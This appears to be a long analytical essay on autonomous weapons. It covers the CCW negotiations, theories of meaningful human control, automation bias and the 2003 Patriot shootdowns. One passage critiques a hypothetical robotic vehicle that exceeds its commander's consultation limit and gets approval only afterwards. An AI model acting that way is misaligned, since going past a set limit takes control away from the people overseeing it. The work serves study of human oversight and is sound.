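The December text does not expressly address a platform that changes weapons. It describes a system as a combination of "one or more weapons" and technological components, so the tracked robot with its rifle, mortar and breaching charge could count as one system or as three. The choice between these readings affects what lawyers have to review and trainers have to teach.

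Under the text, states were to review modifications that significantly affected either how a system identifies, selects and engages targets or its "anticipated effects". Replacing a rifle with a mortar leaves the software unchanged but greatly changes the effects, so it would arguably have required a review. But if lawyers had reviewed the robot with all three weapons from the start, switching between them might not have counted as a modification.

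The group could not agree on this rule. At the preparatory meeting, France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, and the United States said the question of "when and how" to review modifications needed more time. France also listed limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters. Negotiators seem to have dropped those limits very late, because Türkiye was still recording its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters on the afternoon of 4 September.

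One training provision in the December text covers the capabilities and limitations of a system's "autonomous functions", which an operator could master without learning how far mortar fragments travel. Another covers a weapon's anticipated effects, which would include how far the fragments travel, but it does not require separate training for each weapon that a platform can carry.

### Whether the phrase creates a duty

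Türkiye gave the narrowest reading just before the adoption. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing law, and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as describing obligations each state already has. It also said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

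Part of the reason is that Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty with detailed rules on attacks. It did not want its consent in Geneva to count as an admission that such rules bind every state as customary law. The worry is reasonable, because agreed conclusions of this kind can contribute to customary law if states follow them in practice and come to regard them as binding.

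Russia and the United States hold that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. American delegates have objected to "meaningful human control" as a legal requirement because the phrase means different things to different states and in different contexts. Some governments also hesitate to limit a technology that might give them a military advantage or allow more discriminate attacks.

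The best argument on this side is that the existing duties apply to every weapon without anyone having to define autonomy. They already prohibit an attack whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Russia's claim about reduced harm is less persuasive as an objection to regulation. Russia gave no figures, and a more accurate weapon would still be accurate if its use were limited in area and time.

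The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law in two places. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk striking civilians, or fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a machine that fires on a sensor match would probably not meet that standard.

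The ICRC would permit autonomous weapons to strike objects only if they are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the counter-example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries troops but may have returned to ordinary service before the weapon arrives. The restriction has a military drawback, because an autonomous weapon could not attack a civilian lorry full of ammunition even when the attack would be lawful. The ICRC says earlier versions of the rolling text contained this limit, and it cites the December provision on military objects.

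Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) gives another reason for a binding rule: nobody can bear meaningful responsibility for a weapon without meaningful control over it. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation similarly wanted to keep "human control" in the draft so that it would be possible to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon causes a violation. Austria, which also wants a treaty, warned that without one each country will develop its own interpretation of the law. The interpretations in British and American policy are already worded differently.

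Türkiye is right that the report creates no legal obligations. In practice, the two sides differ most over whether a commander may send an autonomous weapon against enemy fighters in an area where she expects no civilians. The existing-law view allows this if she is satisfied that the strikes will be lawful, but the ICRC's treaty would prohibit it however carefully she planned. Under either view, the robot operator who approves each shot could fire at the same fighters, unless the robot could also attack people by itself.

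### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference recommended that the parties endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Support for a treaty had been growing. By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of its members. In a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, arguing that open-ended talks would stall while armies kept deploying the weapons.

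The conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November without such a mandate. Anews reported that the parties instead gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. A binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the parties had missed an opportunity.

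The published accounts do not name the governments that refused a treaty mandate. Under the consensus rule, a single state could block one, and several had expressed reluctance in September. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. India asked for time to continue deliberating and to compare how states apply the agreed elements at home. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. France preferred a mandate to negotiate but offered to accept whatever everyone could support. The two-year mandate gives treaty supporters a deadline and an instrument to work on, without committing their opponents to be bound by it.

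The opponents also had a reason not to block all agreement. Before the September session, Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) observed that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed a binding instrument but might still want the group to agree on its elements. If the talks had collapsed, supporters of a treaty could have taken the subject to a forum where no single state has a veto.

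The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. These resolutions do not bind states, and the early ones supported the Geneva talks without trying to replace them. Stop Killer Robots called the 2025 resolution "a modest approach" because it did not call for urgent negotiations on a treaty. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. The ICRC describes it as a call to negotiate "an instrument", which could be a treaty or a voluntary code, so the vote does not show that all 163 want binding rules.

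Supporters of a treaty could also act within the CCW. Under Article 8(2), the parties must hold a conference to negotiate a new protocol if a majority of them, and at least 18, agree. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted would be enough, and Panama proposed in September that states explore this route. But a protocol binds only the states that join it, and the governments most hesitant about new rules include major military powers. Although South Africa wants treaty negotiations, it cautioned against moving the talks outside the convention and splitting them among several forums.

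## What makes an approval meaningful

The Pentagon directive and the Geneva text do not specify how much a person must know, or be able to do, when she approves an attack. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers have proposed answers, mostly under the name of meaningful human control. They agree that someone who fires whenever a light comes on does not have such control, but disagree about whether she lacks information, a choice between targets, a machine that responds to her reasons, or an organisation that has already done the checking.

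They also disagree about whether control is a separate duty. Horowitz and Scharre describe one school that sees meaningful human control as a way to design and use weapons so that people can comply with the existing law of war. Another school sees it as an additional rule, under which a weapon that satisfied every existing law would still be illegal without meaningful human control. The first school can demand only the control that legal compliance needs, while the second can insist that a human decides whether another human dies, even where a machine would reach the same answer.

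### What the approver must know

Horowitz and Scharre looked at how armed forces already use weapons and drew out three components of control:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

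Horowitz and Scharre reject any definition that would rule out weapons in long and uncontroversial use, because states would not adopt it and it would miss what is new about autonomy. They apply this test to the 2014 demands of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, that commanders have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of quickly aborting the attack. They reply that armies have lacked full awareness since at least the catapult, and that a stone cannot be called back once it leaves a sling. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. They still count the pilot as in control, because he uses that information and his knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether to fire. They therefore prefer Article 36's standard of "adequate"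 information.

The argument from history is convincing against a demand for complete knowledge, but weaker against a demand for a way to stop the attack. A thrown stone lands near its target within seconds, whereas a munition that searches for hours may find objects that nobody considered at launch, so the ability to call it off partly substitutes for aiming. Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can recall, provided that trained operators understand how the weapons will behave where they are used. Control then depends almost entirely on how well the operators can predict what the weapon will do.

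*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* also starts from knowledge of the weapon's functions and effects, and lists three ways a controller's awareness can fail. She may not understand the system, may trust it too much, or may know too little about where it is operating. The operator of the robot outside the house could have any of these problems without feeling unsure. For example, she might know the street well but not know that the software labels anyone holding a long, thin object as armed.

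### How much of the choice the software has made

Even a well-informed operator has little to decide if software has already reduced the options to one. The roboticist Noel Sharkey ranked weapons by how much of the target selection they leave to a person. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt his ranking slightly and propose where the law should allow each level.

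| Level | What the software does | What the person does | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, by default |
| 2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack | Everywhere, by default |
| 3 | Selects targets | Must approve them before the attack | Planned attacks on targets that people have already chosen; attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
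| 4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises, and can override or abort | Purely defensive weapons that strike equipment |
| 5 | Selects and attacks targets to meet goals set beforehand | Nothing further | Nowhere, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of target is still traceable to a person |

Levels 3 and 4 would be exceptions, allowed only for weapons and uses that states had agreed on internationally. The two scholars reject a single standard for all weapons because the risks depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A system that learns, loiters or moves in a swarm is harder to predict and so needs closer control. In every case, they argue, a human must fill three roles. The human catches errors that a person would notice but a machine would not, as when an image classifier mistook a turtle for a rifle. The human can also be held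 criminally responsible, and makes the moral decision to take or spare a life.

The third role goes beyond checking that a target is lawful, because a soldier may decline to kill an enemy even when the law allows it. The philosopher Susanne Burri sees nothing disrespectful in a machine attacking a combatant, just as there is nothing inconsiderate about a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on the target's status. Their answer will persuade people who already think a combatant is owed a human decision, but it is less likely to persuade someone who cares mainly about how many people die. The other two roles do not depend on settling this dispute.

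An early version of the Brimstone missile worked only in an autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for laser guidance so that a person could select the target.

The invented robot operates at level 3, because its software selects the figure at the window and waits for approval. The target is a person who has appeared unexpectedly in a place where civilians may live, so none of the exceptions applies. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore require the operator to find the target herself or choose it from several candidates. Their rule is stricter than the American directive, which appears to treat the robot as semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review. An argument for the stricter rule is that an operator choosing among candidates has to compare them, whereas she could confirm the software's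 selection without looking further.

The levels describe how the work is divided, which is only part of what makes an approval meaningful. An operator at level 2 might click on the first suggestion, while another at level 3 might study the image for several minutes. If only one figure is visible, the software has no alternative to suggest, and level 2 becomes level 3.

### Whether the system responds to human reasons

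Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) builds on guidance control, an idea from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will. Roughly, a person guides an action if her own way of making decisions produces it and would respond to good reasons to act differently. Someone with a severe mental disorder may act on her own desires and still lack this control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to actions people carry out through machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

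The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Suppose the operator wants to shoot the figure at the window because he is firing at her unit. If he drops his weapon and raises his hands, she no longer has that reason to shoot. Tracking then requires that the shot not happen, either because she sees the surrender and withholds approval or because the software stops the attack.

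The *tracing* condition requires that people can always trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. A signature alone is a poor basis for this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that someone may intentionally contribute to an attack and still lack meaningful control, because she cannot understand what the system can do or cannot respond appropriately under the circumstances.

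Neither condition requires an operator to approve fire. A weapon that nobody supervises could in principle satisfy both, and a robot that waits for approval could fail the tracking condition if its camera is too poor to show a surrender. The two philosophers therefore argue that having a person in the loop is not enough. That person may influence one part of the process but not the part that matters most morally, or may have too little information or too few options.

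Tracking is harder to apply when people have different reasons. The commander may want the house cleared quickly, the operator may want to spare anyone behind the door, and the engineers may have set the software to miss as few fighters as possible. A robot that follows one person's reasons may ignore another's. The law binds everyone involved, which settles some of these conflicts, but it leaves room for judgement about how much risk to accept.

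Miller (2025), a philosopher who studies collective responsibility, argues that machines cannot recognise moral reasons at all. Programmers can only give them physical stand-ins, such as the colour of a uniform, the presence of a weapon or the distance to the next person. If he is right, a machine tracks human reasons only as well as the stand-ins match them. A raised rifle may be a fairly good stand-in for taking part in the fighting, but surrender takes many forms, some ambiguous. This is a reason to give a human the parts of the decision where the stand-ins are poor, provided she can see what she needs to.

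The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a more exact test, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

1. if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in all relevantly similar situations.

Designers usually build an approval button with the first part in mind. The second part fails if the robot can fire without approval, or if the same prompt goes to another operator who approves it. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the commander must be confident that the real situation resembles the one she has in mind. She may have little basis for that confidence on a crowded, fast-changing battlefield.

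### Control spread across an organisation

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, argues that this debate focuses too much on the person who fires. In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 ICRC blog post drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, she describes an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an aim point, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended weapon. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the area from which the satellite-guided bomb can reach the coordinates. The bomb's computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot presses a switch. He probably never sees the compound, and he does not gather intelligence about it or analyse whether the attack is lawful.

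On a narrow view of control, the pilot resembles someone who presses a button when a light comes on. Ekelhof thinks it may be wrong to judge him in isolation, and would ask instead how the whole military organisation ensures control over critical decisions, since many people make them at different times. Other scholars had already disagreed about this. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Mark Roorda held that following NATO's targeting procedures can preserve meaningful control, while Peter Asaro insisted that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

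Ekelhof's description of the pilot is persuasive, and it is compatible with the view of Horowitz and Scharre, who allow each person to rely on what others have decided so long as this does not become blind trust. The pilot's reliance is reasonable because specific people examined that compound, and a compound does not move. Nobody at headquarters has examined the figure at the window, since nobody knew he would be there. The operator is the only human who has seen him, so no earlier decision can replace her judgement of who he is. Ekelhof herself notes that a pilot's part in legal compliance may be very different if the target appears during the mission.

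Spreading control also makes it easier for each person to assume that someone else did the checking. Anyone who relies on distributed control should therefore be able to name who judged the target's status, who estimated the harm to civilians, and who could still have stopped the attack.

### Software as a form of control

Tim McFarland includes programmers among the people who exercise control. In a 2018 post on the ICRC blog, he argues that an autonomous weapon is a computer running instructions that humans wrote, so an army deciding whether to use one is choosing between a human decision made during the attack and a decision process that humans specified earlier. On this view, meaningful control means taking whatever measures, human or technical, will ensure that the operation follows the commander's intent and the law. Those measures need not include a person in the loop. The post does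 not represent the position of the ICRC, which reserves legal determinations for humans.

McFarland is right that the software is not a rival commander with its own aims. On his account, armed forces may also rely on an autonomous function only as far as they can show that it works within the legal limits. But the programmer's decision is general. She may have decided that the software should label people with rifles as targets without deciding anything about the figure at the window. A reader of the post similarly doubted whether a programmer's choice of software design amounts to a judgement that a particular object is a military objective.

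Another reader asked how programmers could control a machine that learns. McFarland replied that developers would have to limit what the machine could learn and verify that every learned behaviour stayed acceptable. He left open whether lawyers would need to review each significant new behaviour or only the learning process. His view therefore supports relying on functions that engineers can test thoroughly, such as steering a missile towards a marked vehicle. It offers less support for relying on software to recognise a civilian, because nobody can list in advance every way a civilian may appear.

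In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the idea of control with that of command. They argue that close supervision wastes the speed of autonomous machines and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. They would treat machines more like subordinates under mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves the method to others. Accountability would then rest on the procedures and norms of the whole military unit, as well as on the individual commander.

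Their main example is a fictional evacuation. A commander tells a robotic vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through and approves.

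The detour was a sensible way to save a life, and a human driver might well have done the same. But the vehicle exceeded the limit at which the commander had said it should consult her, and she approved the detour only afterwards. If a robot exceeded a limit on whom it could shoot, later approval would not help the person it had shot. Hepworth and colleagues do not extend the example to firing. They also concede that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. Their proposal suits transport and reconnaissance better than the use of force, unless armies treat some of the commander's limits as absolute.

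### Who takes the blame

An inquiry may blame the person nearest to an attack even if nobody had real control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and the organisation behind it. An approval button makes this easier because it leaves a record that a particular person said yes.

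There may also be nobody to blame. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite the incident as a real example of the fear that a weapon may hit the wrong target and nobody will be responsible. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how a trial might end with nobody held responsible. The commander could say she had no way to predict the machine's error, and the programmers, manufacturers and weapon reviewers could say they had limited roles and no means of testing for every battlefield. State compensation would help the victims, but Amoroso and Tamburrini think it could not replace the condemnation that a criminal conviction expresses.

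In both situations, someone can be blamed for what they did not control. Naming a responsible person in advance does not solve this, because it gives that person no more control. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Punishing someone who lacked them may be unfair, and prosecutors may find it hard to convince a court.

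Miller suggests sharing the responsibility. He imagines a soldier who reports a man apparently burying a bomb. Analysts confirm this from drone video, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the death. The order does not excuse the operator, because she freely chooses to fire and should not do so if the attack would be unlawful. Her choice also does not excuse analysts who identified the man carelessly. Miller would have armies build these duties into each role in advance. In the worst cases he would consider criminal liability for the unit as well, with heavier punishment for commanders than for subordinates.

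When a weapon fires unless a supervisor stops it, Miller thinks she normally needs enough time and information to make an informed judgement about each target. Against a mass attack by enemy aircraft, he would require only that she be able to stop the whole response, not that she judge each attacker separately. His hardest case is a single attacker, close to civilians, that comes too fast for anyone to make an informed override. He thinks using the weapon might still be justified if the attacker would otherwise kill a very large number of civilians. The commanders who chose to deploy the weapon would then be responsible for the result. This is fairer than holding the supervisor responsible, because she could stop the weapon but had no time to judge whether she should.

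Joint responsibility is a good answer to the crumple zone only if each person's share matches what that person knew and could change. Otherwise an army could declare everyone responsible and still punish only the operator.

### Six conditions for an approval

Taken together, these accounts support six conditions. They apply to one shot or to a whole class of targets.

1. **Relevant information.** The approver knows enough about the target, the surroundings and the purpose of the attack to judge whether it is lawful. She also knows why the software proposed the target and where it tends to make mistakes.
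2. **Knowledge of the weapon's effects.** She knows what this weapon is likely to do in this place, including how accurate it is, how far its effects spread and what they might pass through.
3. **Enough time.** She can take in the information, resolve an obvious doubt and decide before she has to act.
4. **Real freedom to refuse.** She may say no without punishment or pressure, and neither her orders nor the design of the console treats approval as the only acceptable answer.
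5. **A refusal that takes effect.** If she says no, the weapon does not attack, and nobody sends the same request elsewhere until someone approves it.
6. **Answerability.** Investigators can establish who made which judgement and on what information, and each person answers for what he or she could know and control.

The first three conditions develop Horowitz and Scharre's account. Freedom to refuse is not on their list, but a decision is hardly conscious and informed if only one answer is acceptable. The fifth condition follows from the second part of Himmelreich's test, and the sixth from tracing and the crumple zone problem. On Ekelhof's argument, people may meet some of the conditions by relying on others, as the F-16 pilot relies on the planners' information about the compound, but each operator must personally be free to refuse.

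Several of the conditions are matters of degree, and the list sets no minimum number of seconds or facts. Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another, so ten minutes of thought is not enough if the robot can fire after the operator refuses. The conditions apply to the approval and not the attack, because a careful operator can still approve a shot that turns out to be wrong, and a lawful target can be hit by luck after a careless approval.

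### Two approvals at the window

The robot now carries its rifle, and the box labelled "armed person" appears around the figure upstairs. In the first version, the operator has watched the window for a minute and seen the man fire twice at her unit. She knows the software sometimes mistakes tools for weapons, so she checks the camera image herself and clearly sees his rifle. She also knows that a bullet from the robot's rifle can pass through the wall behind him. Another soldier, watching the back of the house, radios her that the family who lived there left that morning.

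The robot is behind cover and nobody is in immediate danger, so she can wait. Her commander has told operators that they may reject any target without giving a reason, and in tests the robot has always lowered its weapon when an operator rejected a target. The system records the video, the radio message and her decision. She looks once more for any sign of surrender, sees none, and approves. This approval meets all six conditions. It also comes close to meeting Amoroso and Tamburrini's requirements, because she had picked out the man before the software did.

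In the second version, the man, the rifle and the label are the same, but the console shows only a still thermal image, cropped to the edges of the box. The operator sees a warm shape and something long. She has not heard any shots and does not know who else is in the house or what the software counts as a weapon. She knows the rifle well and has as much time as she wants. If she rejects the target, the robot will hold its fire, but her commander requires a written explanation for every rejection but not for approvals. Two operators who rejected targets last week have lost their posts, and she presses the button to approve.

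This approval fails the first and fourth conditions, even though the man may be the same fighter and the shot may be lawful. It probably also fails the sixth. If the long object turns out to be a broom, investigators will find the operator's name beside the approval but may find no record of the people who cropped the image and punished the refusals. A log containing only the label, the time and her name would be identical in both versions.

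## Whether operators notice the machine's mistakes

An approval step prevents a wrongful attack only if the operator notices that the machine is wrong. She can fail to notice for several reasons. She may have contrary evidence on her screen and accept the machine's answer anyway, which is automation bias. She may have watched for so long without incident that she misses the one wrong target nomination. Or the machine may alert her to a situation it has been handling alone, and she may know too little about it to see that anything is wrong. These problems can occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

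### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow bad advice. A person who approves targets at a console mainly risks the second kind. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a 1999 experiment in which people watched gauges while also doing a tracking task. An automated aid sometimes gave wrong directions, and 39 of the 40 participants made errors of commission even though they could have checked the directions against other information.

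Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied this problem in missile control. The Navy was developing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that controllers could redirect in flight, and wanted to know how much a computer should help them choose which missile to send to a new target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested 64 engineering students who had trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz. Each student got a printed table of the available missiles, with the time left to redirect each one, and circled a choice. Every student did this twice, once with symbols that ranked the three candidates and once without. Half of the students also received intelligence that the ranking had not taken into account and that made its first choice wrong.

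The students decided faster with the ranking but were no more accurate overall. They gave more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024), but decided just as quickly, so the conflicting intelligence does not seem to have slowed them down. Cummings and Guerlain dropped the ranking from their next prototype. The computer would still work out which missiles could reach the target, but a person would compare them unaided. The test was small, used paper instead of a working console, and covered the choice of missile, not whether a target was lawful.

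*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after the algorithm's advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people who knew a little more and 16 per cent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

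Some of the advice was right, so participants who changed their answers were not always making a mistake. In practice rounds with no time limit, the average participant identified only 2.65 of five aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who know they are guessing have good reason to listen to advice, so the experiment is better evidence of who defers to a machine than of who defers too much.

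In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the algorithm's advice against the picture. When the algorithm was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

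This makes it harder to assume that soldiers will defer to a machine as readily as students or the public do. Training is a plausible reason for the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also not experienced weapon operators, and no lives depended on their answers.

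The 8.3 per cent figure also understates how often bad advice went uncorrected. If a cadet's first answer was the same wrong answer the machine gave, the cadet had no need to switch, so the trial did not count as automation bias. A similar problem seems to affect the finding that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Judging by the total number of trials, this figure appears to include people whose first answer was already right, so it is weak evidence that cadets distrust good advice as much as civilians do.

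### Watching for a rare error

During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts as their watches wore on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated this for the Royal Air Force and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His subjects spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small, equal steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened at long and irregular intervals. Their accuracy fell by 10 to 15 per cent within the first half-hour and then declined more slowly, although the jumps had not become any harder to see.

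An operator can miss rare errors even when she is fresh. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner.

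Both results suggest that better software may not make human checks safer. If the robot outside the house labels armed men correctly for three months, its operator has less and less reason to study each image, and the next mistake will look much like the targets she has been approving. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which similarly found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. More accurate software may still lead to fewer wrongful attacks, but the operator is likely to catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

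### Coming in late

Situation awareness means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People build it partly by doing the work themselves. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave participants a car navigation task with help from an expert system. The five levels of control ranged from participants making every decision to the system making them all. The system then failed, and participants had to continue alone.

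Participants who had left the decisions to the machine took longer to decide after it failed. They knew the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. Participants who had kept some of the decisions lost less of this understanding. Endsley and Kiris attribute most of the loss to the change from active work to passive monitoring.

An operator who approves fire may find it hard to notice what she has missed. Suppose a robot searches two houses by itself, then stops in front of a third and asks for approval. The operator may carefully study a clear image of the window. But if a family ran into the house while she was attending to something else, she will see nothing in the image that prompts her to ask about them. She also needs to know what happened at the scene before the robot asked for approval.

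### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot system, which shot down two friendly jets in the Iraq war, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them. The first jet it hit was a British Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the jet was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters.

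Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile for two reasons. The aircraft had just begun to descend, and its path matched criteria based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not on those that Iraq was likely to have. It also did not answer an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the two airmen did not know about.

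The Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, but the system had misclassified an aircraft. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide. They fired within their rules of engagement, killing both airmen aboard. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

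The crew could not see the wider air picture that might have shown them a friendly jet. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms.

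Automation bias explains only part of this. The crew checked the label, but their one independent test seemed to confirm it, and they had little evidence against it. A more sceptical crew might have held fire a few more seconds, at the risk of being hit if the label was right. Patriot crews did have some reason for doubt. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a battery, recalled in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that operators saw incoming missiles that did not exist, and that Patriot sometimes identified American aircraft as ballistic missiles.

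In early April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a *Washington Post* report in the AI Incident Database. Operators at all three sites therefore failed to catch the error.

Accounts differ on how much control the crews had. Cummings writes that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, which would put them on the loop. The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and launched the missile themselves. On that account, the crew approved the shot rather than failing to veto it in time.

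The investigations proposed different remedies. The British Ministry of Defence's published recommendations mostly concern IFF equipment and airspace. They include an IFF check after take-off, a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, and closer coordination between the people who plan and run air operations. The British inquiry also faulted the broad classification criteria and the training, but the recommendations leave action on both to the Americans. Central Command found no negligence by the crew and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

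The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, went further in January 2005. SpaceNews reported that the panel concluded Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also criticised how the identification systems performed and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. A greater role for operators would not have helped the Tornado crew much if the operators had still seen only the symbol and an unanswered IFF query.

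### Checks that worked

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. The system's satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

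In November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack after someone ran a training scenario on a live computer. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found no sign of missiles, and stood down. Both here and in Petrov's case, people could compare the warning with a separate source of information, which the Patriot crew mostly lacked. Petrov also had an idea of what a real attack would look like.

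Human checks can also add errors. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Cummings puts more of the blame on the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending. Controllers had to calculate this themselves by comparing readings, and they wrongly concluded that the climbing airliner was descending towards them. Both accounts can be true, because a hard-to-read display can lead a crew to reject a correct identification.

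### Measuring what the check adds

These cases do not show how often human checks work, because errors that people catch cause no damage and rarely lead to an inquiry. To measure a check, an army needs to know how many wrong target nominations its operators reject and how many correct ones they reject by mistake.

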